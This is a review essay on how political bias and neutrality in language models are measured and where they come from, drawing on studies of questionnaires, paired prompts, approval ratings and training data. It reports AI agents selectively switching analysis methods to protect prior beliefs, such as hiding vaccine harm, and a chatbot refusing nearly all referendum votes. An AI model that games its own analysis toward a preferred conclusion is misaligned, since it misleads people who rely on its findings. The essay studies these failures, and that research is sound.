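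Expert opinion can also mix facts with values. The Stanford study asked models whether the United States should keep the death penalty. Hall, one of the researchers, says people might agree on the basic facts about this topic but disagree about which values matter most. Criminologists can say whether executions deter murder, but their training gives them no special authority on whether murderers deserve to die. A model that reports their findings on deterrence as evidence and their moral views as expert consensus has taken a side on the moral question.

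Expert consensus does not always favour the left. Most economists think rent control reduces the supply of good housing, which many left-wing supporters of the policy dispute. The political lean of a model that follows the evidence will therefore depend partly on which questions people ask it.

### False balance and persuasive neutrality

False balance means presenting two positions as if the evidence supported them about equally when it does not. A reader who knows nothing about a subject and sees an answer with three arguments for each side will reasonably conclude that the question is close. If the evidence makes one side 99% likely to be right, the answer has misled her, even if every sentence in it is true.

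Stray makes a similar point in defence of neutrality. A writer can deceive people using only true facts, by leaving some out, choosing unusual examples or questioning only one side's sources. He concludes that accuracy is not enough and that a chatbot also needs a standard of fairness. False balance shows that giving each side equal space is not enough either.

Stray's own standard, maximum equal approval, avoids part of the problem because it does not require an answer to leave opinions unchanged. If one side has much better arguments, a neutral answer can set out both cases and still persuade most readers. Stray discusses an experiment in early 2024 by Potter and colleagues, in which conversations with several models made people of all political orientations more likely to say they would vote for Biden, by up to two percentage points. The models had been told to include their own subjective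 thoughts, but not to persuade. Stray thinks the shift alone does not prove bias, because it would be legitimate if good arguments caused it, though not if the models had left out important information.

This standard is harder to meet for a model that also says which side is right. Suppose an answer sets out both cases and then concludes that the evidence favours one. It might win 70% approval from the side it favours and 30% from the other, while the same answer without its conclusion wins 50% from each. Stray's rule selects the second version, even if the conclusion was correct. He expects the rule to favour rigorous answers when the participants value accuracy, but they would have to value it enough to approve of an answer that says they are wrong. In practice, the rule discourages the model from stating a conclusion, though the arguments it presents can still change minds.

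The rule also needs a cut-off for fringe views. Stray counts a view as significant if many people hold it or if it has consequences for many people. Neither condition depends on the evidence, so under this rule the answer should include popular falsehoods. He would rather let influential false beliefs fail on their merits than ignore them. But he calls the cut-off perhaps the most challenging part of his proposal, and warns that someone could exploit it by planting text that makes a view look more widespread than it is.

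### Do models get economics wrong in one direction?

In *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested models for an ideological lean on questions whose answers can be checked against published results. They used 10,490 findings from leading economics and finance journals. Each finding has a cause (such as a rise in the minimum wage), an outcome (such as employment) and a sign, which is the effect the original researchers estimated (positive, negative, insignificant or mixed). A model reads a description of the setting, without the result, and predicts the sign.

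To find the politically contested cases, the team asked four language models what supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would each expect. The models did not see the published results. The two expectations differed in 1,056 cases, and in 878 of these the published sign matched one of them. Two economics professors reviewed a sample of 126 classifications; one accepted 94% and the other 98%.

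Of the 20 models tested, 17 were more accurate when the interventionists were right than when the market side was. The other three, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, were slightly more accurate when the market side was right. Closed models averaged 72.5% when the interventionists were right and 64.1% when the market side was. Open models averaged 66.1% and 51.9%. The average gap across models was about 20 points on healthcare but one point on trade.

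The errors tilted the same way, toward intervention, in 15 of the 20 models. This count understates the tilt, because errors toward intervention were possible only in the 371 cases where the interventionist view was wrong, while errors toward the market view were possible in 507. When Lee and colleagues used equal numbers of both kinds of case, matched by subject and difficulty, the errors of 18 models tilted toward intervention. The gap in accuracy also remained after the matching and after several changes to the wording of the prompt.

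Much of this asymmetry could come from a reasonable use of base rates rather than from ideological bias. The published sign favoured the interventionists in 57.7% of the 878 cases, so it makes sense for a model that has learned this from the literature to choose their sign more often when it can't determine the answer. Suppose a model can determine some of the answers and guesses the rest, choosing the interventionist sign 57.7% of the time. Its gap would be about 10 points if its overall accuracy matched the average closed model's, and about 13 points if it matched the average open model's. The observed gaps are 8.5 points for closed models and 14.2 for open ones.

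Not every model fits this explanation. Claude Opus 4.6 was about as accurate overall as the average closed model, but its gap was −3.3 points. The prior belief may also be wrong about the economy even if it accurately reflects published research. Lee and colleagues warn that published results depend on which questions economists choose to study and which findings they manage to publish. If this selection favours intervention, a model that follows the literature closely can still mislead a government about markets.

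Hagendorff thinks post-training introduces the lean, but two Qwen base models already had gaps of about 10 and 12 points, which tuning widened to 20 and 16. More recent models in the study tended to have smaller gaps, so the asymmetry doesn't seem to be an unavoidable result of making models more capable.

### The same data under a different name

Lee and colleagues asked models to predict results they had not seen. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (Yang, 2026) instead gave models data to analyze. In its medical task, an agent received 20,000 synthetic patient records and had to decide whether an exposure caused throat cancer. The numbers were the same in every run, but the exposure was labeled alcohol in some, COVID-19 vaccination in others, and "X" in the rest.

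The exposure did cause cancer in these records. An analyst who adjusted for age and earlier illness would find an odds ratio of about 1.8 to 1.9, where 1 means no effect. But the records also included follow-up visits and medication use from after the exposure. Adjusting for these could hide the harm, because adjusting for events that follow an exposure can remove part of its measured effect.

All four models had earlier rated alcohol the most likely cause of throat cancer and vaccination the least likely. When they analysed the data, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GLM-5.2 consistently found harm from alcohol but not from vaccination. These three were also more likely to find fraud in a set of election returns when it was labelled as coming from Venezuela rather than the United States. GPT-5.6 Sol reached the same medical conclusion whatever the exposure, but the country label affected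 its answers about elections.

Reaching a different verdict on the same data can be rational. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior odds of a claim by the strength of the new evidence. Suppose the data are 20 times as likely if the exposure causes cancer as if it does not. An analyst who was 90% sure of the claim about alcohol should end up more than 99% sure. One who gave the vaccine claim a 1% chance should raise it only to about 17%, and could still answer no. The name of the exposure is informative because the analyst can use it to identify which earlier research applies.

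But prior beliefs should not lead an analyst to change methods whenever a result is unwelcome. To test for this, Yang built a second set of records in which the exposure was harmless but the mistaken adjustment made it look harmful. The table gives the share of runs in which an agent's preferred analysis included the mistaken adjustment.

| Agent | Harmful exposure, "alcohol" | Harmful exposure, "vaccine" | Harmless exposure, "alcohol" | Harmless exposure, "vaccine" |
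|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 8% | 12% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 40% | 72% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Gemini and GLM made the mistake more often for vaccines when it hid real harm, and more often for alcohol when it made harm appear where there was none. Claude often made it for vaccines in the first set of records but never in the second. A belief that follow-up visits matter more for vaccines than for alcohol would not explain this, because an agent that held it would have treated the two the same way in both sets. Yang calls the pattern suggestive evidence of motivated reasoning, meaning the agents handled evidence selectively to protect what they already believed. Claude also ran about four times as many commands after first finding the correct result when that result showed harm from a vaccine.

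Clearer instructions reduced the problem but did not remove it. GLM-5.2 found harm from the vaccine in only 12% of the original runs, 28% when the task specified that the total effect was wanted, and 46% when the task also identified which measurements came after the exposure. It found harm from alcohol in 100% of runs under all three versions of the task.

The models' beliefs about vaccines and American elections match mainstream expert opinion and are usually reliable. But a model that protects them in this way will be slow to detect the rare case where the new data are right and the consensus is wrong. Developers can probably avoid much of this problem, since GPT-5.6 Sol often applied a fixed rule of analysis regardless of the intermediate results.

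Models have similar trouble outside politics. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models to work out a hidden rule about triples of numbers by proposing examples. The models mostly proposed triples that would confirm their guess. Prompts that encouraged them to look for counterexamples raised their average success rate from 42% to 56%. At least some failures to follow political evidence may therefore come from ordinary bad reasoning rather than partisanship.

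Human partisans are also a poor guide to how models fail. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) repeated four experiments on political reasoning and found that models did not reproduce the human pattern, though they misjudged the strength of arguments. When *Mind the (Belief) Gap* (2025) gave agents political identities, the agents did prefer sources who shared their politics, even on a task unrelated to politics. Because those identities were assigned, this result doesn't show that models take a side by default.

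The University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias* reports that models judged identical texts differently once told who the author was, and were strongly biased against Chinese authors. An author's record can be relevant to whether a claim is true, but nationality alone is poor evidence of an argument's quality.

In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) found that larger and more capable pretrained models revised their probabilities more consistently with the theorem. But the theorem doesn't determine which beliefs a model should start with, and much of the political dispute is about those.

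### When models agree about what matters

Moral questions have no records to reanalyse. In the second half of 2025, an independent writer asked five models, including Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Olmo 3, whether anything matters, using prompts meant to draw out unbiased reasoning from evidence. All five answered that some things do matter, and based this on suffering, wellbeing and consciousness. They generally reached this answer even after setting out the case for nihilism or moral relativism and comparing it with the alternative.

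The writer doubted that training for harmlessness had produced these answers. One of the five models, a version of Mistral called Dolphin, has so little of this training that it will explain how to make a bomb, but it gave much the same answers as the others. The writer preferred the explanation that the models had reasoned their way to the conclusion from what they know about the world, including the fact that some beings feel pain. If so, developers might be able to use a model's own moral reasoning to guide its behaviour.

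The agreement between the models does little to support this. Nearly every moral tradition in their training text treats suffering as bad, so models that merely repeated the text would agree as well. In Bayesian terms, agreement favours good reasoning over shared training only to the extent that

P(agreement | good reasoning) / P(agreement | shared training)

is greater than 1. If both explanations make agreement 95% likely, the ratio is exactly 1, and five matching answers leave the question where it was. Dolphin changes this very little, because removing a model's refusals does not remove what it learned in pretraining.

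The prompts may also have influenced the answers. They called for rational and impartial reasoning, and much of the philosophy written in that style gives a central place to wellbeing. When the writer asked only "Does anything matter?", the answers were more nihilistic or existentialist. A longer prompt may have made the models reason more carefully, or it may have led them to draw on different parts of their training data. The experiment had only 20 to 30 exchanges, all with models trained on similar text, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

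A better test would change the arguments and keep the subject the same. Researchers could give a model a moral argument with a hidden flaw, record its conclusion, and then reveal the flaw. They could repeat this with conclusions that are rare in the training text. A model that was following the argument should become less confident after the flaw is revealed, even if the conclusion is popular. It should not change its conclusion when only the wording changes.

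## Whether current models give neutral answers

Published measurements of recent chatbots range from a strong left-wing lean to almost perfect even-handedness. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the tests. Some researchers make a model agree or disagree with fixed statements, some ask it to help both sides of a dispute, and others show its ordinary answers to members of the public. These results can all be right, because a model might take the left-wing option when it has to choose, write equally good essays for both parties on request, and slightly favour one party when a user asks an open question.

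### Tests that make the model choose

Forced-choice tests usually find a left lean. Löhr, Yuan and Färber (2025), in *The Hidden Bias*, gave the Political Compass questionnaire to eight models from Google, OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek, and counted only whether a model agreed or disagreed with each statement. They labelled the statements by political direction. Their formula for economic lean simplifies to

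lean = (share of right-wing statements accepted) − (share of left-wing statements accepted),

so a model that accepts every left-wing statement and rejects every right-wing one scores −1. All eight models came out economically left-wing and socially libertarian. Their economic scores ran from −0.57 for DeepSeek-Coder-V2 to −0.92 for Llama 3.3, Llama 4 and DeepSeek-R1.

Such questionnaires have a known weakness called acquiescence, the tendency to agree with any statement, and *Framing the Narrative* (2026) gives this as a reason to collect free-text answers as well. Acquiescence can't explain these scores, because a model that agreed with everything would score zero. However, the questionnaire's language did affect GPT-4.1-mini's score, which moved about half a point toward the economic right in Czech.

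The Political Compass has 62 statements, each with four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and no neutral option. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, gave it to ten models of the time without requiring them to choose an answer. Every model failed to pick an option on at least about a quarter of the statements, and the four GPT models together picked one only once. The researchers then read 100 of the answers that the test could not score. Of these, 95 included a disclaimer that the model could not express an opinion, 63 gave arguments for both sides, 22 argued for one side, and only 6 were refusals. The test therefore cannot score the kinds of answers that a neutral chatbot ought to give.

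Anyone who wants a score has to push the model to choose an answer, and the result depends on how they push. Röttger and colleagues tried four instructions, the most extreme of which claimed that the user would otherwise lose their job and their grandmother would die. One Mistral model always chose after any of the four, while the GPT-4 models almost never did. Small changes in wording also affected the answers. GPT-3.5's economic score moved from −1.5 to −3.2, on a scale from −10 to 10, when the prompt told it to state its opinion instead of asking how it perceived the statement. Across ten wordings, its answers contradicted each other on 23 of the 62 statements. But the wording changed the size of the lean more than its direction, since both models in this experiment stayed in the left-wing, libertarian quarter of the chart throughout.

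Those models are obsolete, and newer ones may answer more consistently. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) cites a recent audit in which the choice of model explained over 90% of the variation in scores and phrasing explained under 2%.

Tam draws a stronger conclusion in *The Neutral Mask* (2026), her comparison of Llama 3.1 8B before and after tuning. Forced-choice tests don't allow a balanced answer, so she suggests that the left lean they find may be an artefact of the format. In her view, such a test can give the same result for a model that favours liberal policies and for one whose default choices happen to match liberal answers on a particular set of questions. *Mind the Gap* (2026) offers some support. When 24 models stated their preferences and could also answer "equal preference" or "depends", these neutral answers made up 48% to 100% of each model's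 answers.

This shows that forced choice exaggerates how opinionated models are, but it doesn't rule out a real lean. A model with no tendency would pick left-wing and right-wing options about equally often when it had to choose. Nearly all of the eight models pick the left-wing option most of the time, so they share some tendency, even if it rarely shows in conversation. That tendency could matter in practice because businesses increasingly use models to sort, rank and approve things, and a model can't do those tasks by writing a balanced essay.

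### Concrete proposals instead of principles

Forced choice doesn't always produce a left-wing result. Barmettler ran two Swiss tests that required models to choose. The first compared the answers of 66 models with those of 184 members of parliament on Smartvote, a questionnaire that Swiss voters use to find candidates who share their views. In the second, he gave nine leading models the official summaries of 48 national referendums held between 2021 and 2026 and told them to vote yes or no. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused almost every time, leaving eight models.

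He ranked six parties from left to right and, for each model, correlated this ranking with how often the model agreed with each party. A correlation of −1 means agreement falls steadily from left to right. The average was −0.77 on Smartvote but +0.34 on the referendums, where most models agreed most often with centre and centre-right parties. A model's position on Smartvote did not predict which side it favoured in the referendums.

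Barmettler's preferred explanation is that the models are cautious. Left-wing parties recommend change more often, so a model that supports progressive principles but is cautious about specific bills will agree with those parties less often when it votes on them. Two extreme examples were Grok 4.20, which voted yes in only 3 of the 48 referendums, and Mistral Large, which voted yes in 8. Both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates.

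Memory might also explain the move to the centre, although Barmettler argues that it could not. GPT-5.4 voted with the winning side in 47 of the 48 referendums, and its training text probably included news reports of the results. A model that always voted with the winners would agree with each party exactly as often as that party won, and Swiss centre parties usually win more often than those at the edges. Barmettler checked whether models matched the outcome less often in referendums held after their release and found no significant drop, but he had only eight such votes each for Command A and Llama 4.

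In these results, the left lean largely fails the test of breadth, which is whether a tendency appears across topics and formats. Some models also fail it because their answers depend on the language of the question. GPT-5.4 voted the same way in German, French, Italian and Romansh in 98% of the referendums, but Mistral Large did so in only half.

### Helping both sides on request

Anthropic's November 2025 evaluation uses 1,350 pairs of opposing prompts on 150 topics instead of a questionnaire. In one pair, for example, the prompts ask about healthcare from the Democrats' side and the Republicans' side. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers. The main score, for even-handedness, depends on whether both answers in a pair are similarly detailed, engaged and well supported. Anthropic also measured how often answers acknowledged opposing views and how often models refused.

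Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) reported 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The Claude scores have barely changed over these releases, and they are so close to the maximum that the test is no longer much use for ranking the leading models.

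A high score is good evidence that a model helps both sides equally, and the range of tasks, which includes stories and jokes, is some evidence that it does so broadly. A high score is weaker evidence that the model gives balanced answers unprompted, because a model that wrote equally skilful propaganda for each party would also score very well. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views most often, but in only 46% of its answers, and Sonnet 4.5 did so in 35%. Leaving them out is reasonable when a user has asked for a persuasive essay, but it means that most of the answers behind these high scores were not individually balanced.

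A model could also score well by being evasive. The refusal rate counts outright refusals, which ranged from almost none for Grok 4 to 9% for Llama 4, but not vague answers. As a check, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade the answers to 250 of the prompts. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer only acknowledged that the issue was complex and that people disagreed, without addressing the request. It also passed some pairs in which one side's answer was noticeably more persuasive. Claude gave both kinds of pairs lower scores. The two graders differed most on Llama 4, so its low score depends partly on how strictly the grader treats vague answers.

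The 92% agreement between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on individual pairs sounds reassuring, but most of it could arise by chance. The six models' average score was about 90%. Two graders who each passed 90% of the pairs at random would agree on

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82,

or 82% of them. Agreement of 92% is still better than that, but it leaves plenty of room for the graders to disagree about the pairs that are hard to judge. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), a study of political bias and its measurement, found that automated judges did not agree reliably on subjective properties of answers.

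Anthropic designed the test, used its own model as the main grader, and trains its models for the quality the test measures. It ran the Claude models with the even-handedness rules from its app's system prompt, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with no system prompt. This would have favoured Claude, although Gemini still scored highest. The test mainly covers US politics, and it covers only single replies. Anthropic has published the prompts and grading instructions, though, so anyone can repeat the test with another grader. In April it was working with three outside organisations, including the Foundation for American Innovation, on a broader review that covers political conversations.

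### Questions from angry users

OpenAI's evaluation from October 2025 is closer to ordinary use, because it asks questions instead of requesting essays for a side. It has about 500 questions, made up of five versions of a question on each of 100 topics, from charged liberal to charged conservative. A grader, GPT-5 thinking, scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 0 is best, on five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
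- amplifying the user's charged language
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than another where several legitimate views exist
- declining to answer without a good reason

The worst results for the older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and OpenAI reports that the two GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than earlier ones. These numbers are hard to interpret on their own because even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score zero, so the scale has no obvious point at which a model counts as neutral. The grader was also GPT-5 thinking, one of the models that improved.

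Models showed little or no bias when a question was neutral or slightly slanted, and moderate bias when it was emotionally charged. In every model family tested, charged liberal questions made answers less objective than charged conservative ones did. The models may be more likely to go along with an angry liberal than an angry conservative, or the liberal questions may have been more provocative, since it is difficult to write equally strong insults for opposite sides. Either way, the result bears only on how stable neutral answers are under pressure from a single message.

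OpenAI also applied its grader to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of all responses showed any sign of political bias. Most people use ChatGPT for things like homework, recipes and code, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. An overall rate of 0.01% would mean that 1% of political responses were biased if 1% of all responses concerned politics, and 10% if only 0.1% did. OpenAI attributes the low figure partly to the rarity of politically slanted questions. The estimate suggests that most users seldom encounter political bias, but it doesn't measure how likely an answer to a question about immigration is to be slanted.

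### What readers notice

Developers' tests depend on automated graders, but Westwood, Grimmer and Hall asked the public to judge models' slant in their Stanford study. They collected 24 models' answers to 30 political questions and had Americans compare the slant of the answers head-to-head, without seeing the models' names. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 people made 180,126 evaluations, and Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. Respondents saw OpenAI's models as the most slanted. The Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning.

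Perceived slant doesn't prove bias, because an accurate answer can seem slanted to a reader who has the facts wrong. But Democrats also perceived the slant, so Republican grievance alone can't explain it. Instructing the models to be neutral reduced the perceived slant, particularly among Republicans, and made users more satisfied.

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested approval instead of slant in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, using Stray's standard of maximum equal approval. They adapted 200 questions on 20 divisive US issues from Reddit posts, many of them heated. They collected five models' default answers to each question and had GPT-5.4 write three other versions, two that each took one side and a third with a short paragraph from each side. The 7,434 participants gave their own position on an issue, read one answer without knowing its source, and rated how much they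 approved of it. The table shows average approval on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Answer | Approval on the conservative side | Approval on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.4, told to give both sides | 0.68 | 0.69 |
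| GPT-5.4, told to argue the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, told to argue the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |

Liberals approved of four of the five default answers more than conservatives did. Conservatives approved of GPT-5.4's balanced answers almost as much as liberals did, so the gap of 0.12 in its default answers must come largely from their content, not from a general distrust of AI among conservatives. Compared with the default answers, the balanced ones raised approval by 0.08 among conservatives and lowered it by only 0.03 among liberals. GPT-5.4 can write answers that both sides accept, but it did not do so by default.

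Balanced answers also reduced approval less than one would expect from the commercial argument for partisan chatbots. On average, participants' approval was only 0.06 lower for a balanced answer than for one that argued their own side. The drop was larger on some issues, such as abortion, where conservatives' approval fell by 26%. One participant who read a balanced answer about school vouchers complained that the issue did not have two sides. Approval was also lower when the question was charged, in line with OpenAI's finding.

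These results roughly agree with Anthropic's. The two developers with the largest gaps in approval, OpenAI and Meta, also had the two lowest scores for even-handedness. This could be a coincidence, because the comparison covers only five developers and the two studies mostly tested different versions of their models. Still, it suggests that the two methods detect some of the same behaviour, even though most of Anthropic's prompts name a side, while the model chose what to emphasise in the answers that Stray and colleagues tested.

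Stray and colleagues call the companies' tests proprietary and opaque, which is unfair to Anthropic now that its prompts are public. Their experiment doesn't show how well approval works as a standard for factual questions, because they chose disputes about values, such as whether to tax carbon, and deliberately left out factual ones, such as whether the climate is changing.

### Averages that hide strong views

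Grok looks the most neutral of the five models in the table because its leans on different issues cancel out in the average, leaving almost equal approval from both sides. Its default answers pleased liberals more on abortion, affirmative action and universal basic income, and pleased conservatives more on deportation, transgender athletes and taxing the wealthy. A user who asks only about deportation therefore gets an answer that tends to please conservatives more.

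In *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) told 31 models to pretend to be a member of Congress, a Supreme Court justice or an ordinary voter, then compared their choices with those of real people in these roles. On the main dimension of party politics, the models fell between the Democrats and Republicans in Congress, but they were much closer to Democratic voters than to Republican ones. A model can therefore look moderate or left-wing depending on who it is compared with.

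The voter questions covered eight policy areas, and several models were strongly liberal in some areas and strongly conservative in others. Mistral Nemo was strongly liberal on healthcare, immigration and abortion, but strongly conservative on guns and policing. GPT-4o was the most consistently partisan, with views close to those of strong Democrats in nearly every area.

Part of this finding follows from the test. Aldahoul and colleagues scored each conservative answer as +1 and each liberal answer as −1, and used the variance of a model's answers to measure its inconsistency. If the average answer is *m*, this variance is

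1 − *m*²,

because the square of every answer is 1. A model whose average is at the centre therefore has the highest possible inconsistency. It could not have shown mild views on every question, because the test offered no mild answers. Neither could the human voters, so their apparent inconsistency has the same problem.

The differences between policy areas are better evidence, because random answers would not cluster by area. But the 2022 survey has only about six questions per area. If six answers were chosen by coin toss, at least five would lean in the same political direction 22% of the time, so some of the extreme positions may be due to chance.

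Aldahoul and colleagues also tested whether these positions influence users. They recruited 1,500 people and, for a random selection of policy questions, had them spend at least three minutes with a chatbot that had shown extreme views on the topic. Two-thirds of their messages requested information, and only 3.5% asked for the chatbot's own position. After chatting, people were about 5 percentage points more likely to give the same answer as the model. This is some of the best evidence that forced-choice answers reveal something about ordinary conversations. However, people without a chatbot typically spent only 16 seconds on a question, and thinking for longer might have changed some minds by itself.

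Voting advice raises a similar problem, because a chatbot can treat left and right fairly overall while neglecting particular parties. In February and March 2026, Stephanie Brandl and her colleagues tested the models behind several popular chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini, on Danish voting-advice questionnaires. The models' answers all placed them at the centre or to the left of it, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice*. The team then created fictional voters from the answers of real election candidates and asked the chatbots which party each voter should choose.

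The chatbots recommended three parties far too often: the Red–Green Alliance on the far left, the Moderates in the centre and the free-market Liberal Alliance on the right. Some chatbots never gave the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats as a first choice. These last three parties are all right of centre, but a simple left lean would not explain the frequent recommendations of Liberal Alliance. The chatbots may instead favour parties with distinctive programmes. Unlike most tests of neutrality, this experiment can reveal bad advice without anyone having to decide where the political centre is, because each fictional voter is based on a candidate whose party is known.

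### Verdicts on presidents

The most lopsided results come from *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026), which asked chatbots for verdicts instead of opinions. For 30 days from 13 September 2026, Vasilyev asked them to score 40 actions by the last four US administrations. He used the consumer apps for Claude Opus 5 (at two settings), Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini Flash 3.6 and Mistral's chatbot. A score of +5 meant a hugely beneficial effect on Americans over 50 years, and −5 a hugely harmful one.

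The average scores were +2.65 for Obama's actions, +2.04 for Biden's, −0.67 for Trump's in his first term and −2.95 for Trump's in his second. All five chatbot configurations ranked the administrations in this order. When two configurations scored the same action on the same day, their scores had opposite signs only about 4% of the time.

A Republican might call this proof of bias and a Democrat might say that the chatbots had followed the evidence, but the study can't show which reading is correct. Vasilyev warns that the chatbots' agreement does not show that they are right. He told them in the prompt to rely on empirical evidence and not on political judgement, but he also named the administration responsible for each action and did not test whether naming it affected the scores.

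The choice of actions and their descriptions could also have affected the result. Claude Opus 5, one of the models tested, helped select the actions. The description of the first Trump administration's response to the pandemic begins with "downplaying of the virus", while Biden's vaccination campaign is described as having saved several hundred thousand lives. Both descriptions may be accurate, but their wording already contains much of the conclusion the model might reach. The list does include actions by Trump that many of his critics praise, such as the programme that sped up COVID-19 vaccine development.

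The study also shows that a measurement of neutrality can go out of date within a week. On five days in mid-September, both settings of Opus 5 gave noticeably milder scores. The share of zeros, which meant no lasting effect or effects that cancel out, rose to 8% at one setting and 14% at the other, from no more than 2.5% on other days. Vasilyev found no documented change that would explain this, and a user would have had no sign of it.

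Researchers could distinguish bias from responsiveness to evidence by changing one detail of a prompt at a time. They could attribute the same tariff to Biden in one prompt and Trump in another, then keep the president the same and vary whether the prompt says the tariff raised or lowered wages. A model that follows the evidence should change its assessment when the reported effect on wages changes, but not when only the president's name does. Paired prompts, approval ratings and voting questionnaires don't test this, because they vary the side, the reader or the format while keeping the facts the same.

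## Which stage of training produces the neutrality and the remaining lean

If learning to predict text makes chatbots neutral, base models should already give balanced answers to political questions. If post-training makes them neutral, balance should appear only after tuning, and two teams that tune the same base model on different examples should get different results. The left lean may come from a different stage than the neutrality. A model might learn it from the web and keep it through tuning, or learn it from the much smaller set of examples used to turn it into an assistant.

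A score near the political centre does not show that a model's individual replies are neutral, because a model that argues for the left in half its replies and for the right in the other half also averages a centrist score. A base model that copies the mixture of views in its training text could easily score this way.

### How much politics the training text contains

Most companies keep their training data secret, but a few developers publish theirs. For *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) took random samples from six open training sets, leaving out code and mathematics. Two mid-sized language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, labelled each document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, and Gemma broke ties. The "neutral" label includes everything with no political content, which is most of the web.

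| Training set | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio of left to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | Pretraining of Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining of Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining of OLMo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Final part of OLMo 3's pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| Dolci SFT | Supervised tuning of OLMo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.29 |
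| Dolci DPO | Preference tuning of OLMo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.47 |

Left-leaning documents were 1.66 to 6.29 times as common as right-leaning ones. The post-training sets contained about half as much political content as the pretraining sets, but that content was more one-sided.

The ratios for the pretraining sets are less certain than they look. On 2,923 human-labelled news articles, the classifier found 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones, which suggests that it undercounts the left. But its scores also imply that it wrongly labelled about 8% of the other articles as left-leaning and 5% as right-leaning. These error rates are higher than the shares it found in any of the training sets. Errors at these rates would by themselves produce a left-to-right ratio of about 1.5, though they can't explain a ratio of 6. The classifier probably makes fewer such errors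 on web pages, since a recipe is easier to recognise as neutral than a news article, but the accuracy figures for web documents cover only left- and right-leaning ones. Ceron and colleagues also counted articles from left- and right-leaning news outlets in three of the pretraining sets, without using the classifier, and again found more from the left.

### What the correlation with models' answers can show

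Next, they compared the text with the models' own answers on eight policy issues, such as welfare and immigration. A training set's stance on an issue was

(supporting documents − opposing documents) / (supporting documents + opposing documents),

which runs from −1 to 1. To measure the models' stances, they used 239 statements from European voting-advice questionnaires, in 72 versions each, and sampled 30 answers to every version. The stances of models and training sets had an average correlation of 0.88. For OLMo 3, it was 0.92 between the base model and Dolma 3, 0.96 after supervised tuning (with the tuning data), and 0.93 after DPO. For Pythia it was 0.66 and not statistically significant, because many of the model's answers were invalid.

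Ceron and colleagues infer that pretraining has already established the match between data and answers, but they stress that the correlation doesn't prove a cause. The correlation also measures only whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, not how strong a lean is, so it would stay the same if tuning doubled the strength of every stance. OLMo's stances pointed in the same direction at each stage but differed in strength. The nearly constant correlation is therefore compatible with tuning that made the lean much stronger.

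The training sets are also too similar for a correlation to identify which of them mattered. The four pretraining sets correlate with each other at 0.96 on average. If a model's stances correlate at 0.96 with one set, and that set correlates at 0.96 with another, then the model must correlate with the other set at

0.96² − (1 − 0.96²) ≈ 0.84

or more, even if its developer never used that set. With only eight issues, the estimates are also imprecise. Falcon's correlation of 0.88 has a confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.98. Finally, a language model, GPT-5.4 mini, labelled the documents' stances, so some of the agreement could come from a lean that the labelling model shares with the models under test.

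*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) found no significant correlation between an earlier OLMo model's views on 32 US Supreme Court cases and its post-training data. This result is also inconclusive, because the supervised tuning data had relevant documents for only 15 of the cases and the preference data for only 10. With 10 cases, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a real effect.

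### Base models near the centre, tuned models on the left

Comparing a model before and after tuning is more direct. Santurkar and colleagues did this in 2023 with OpinionQA, a set of Pew Research Center survey questions that lets researchers compare a model's answers with those of Democrats, Republicans and other groups. *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) lists their study among several that found tuned models lean further left than base models. The models Santurkar's team tested are long obsolete, but researchers still use the questions.

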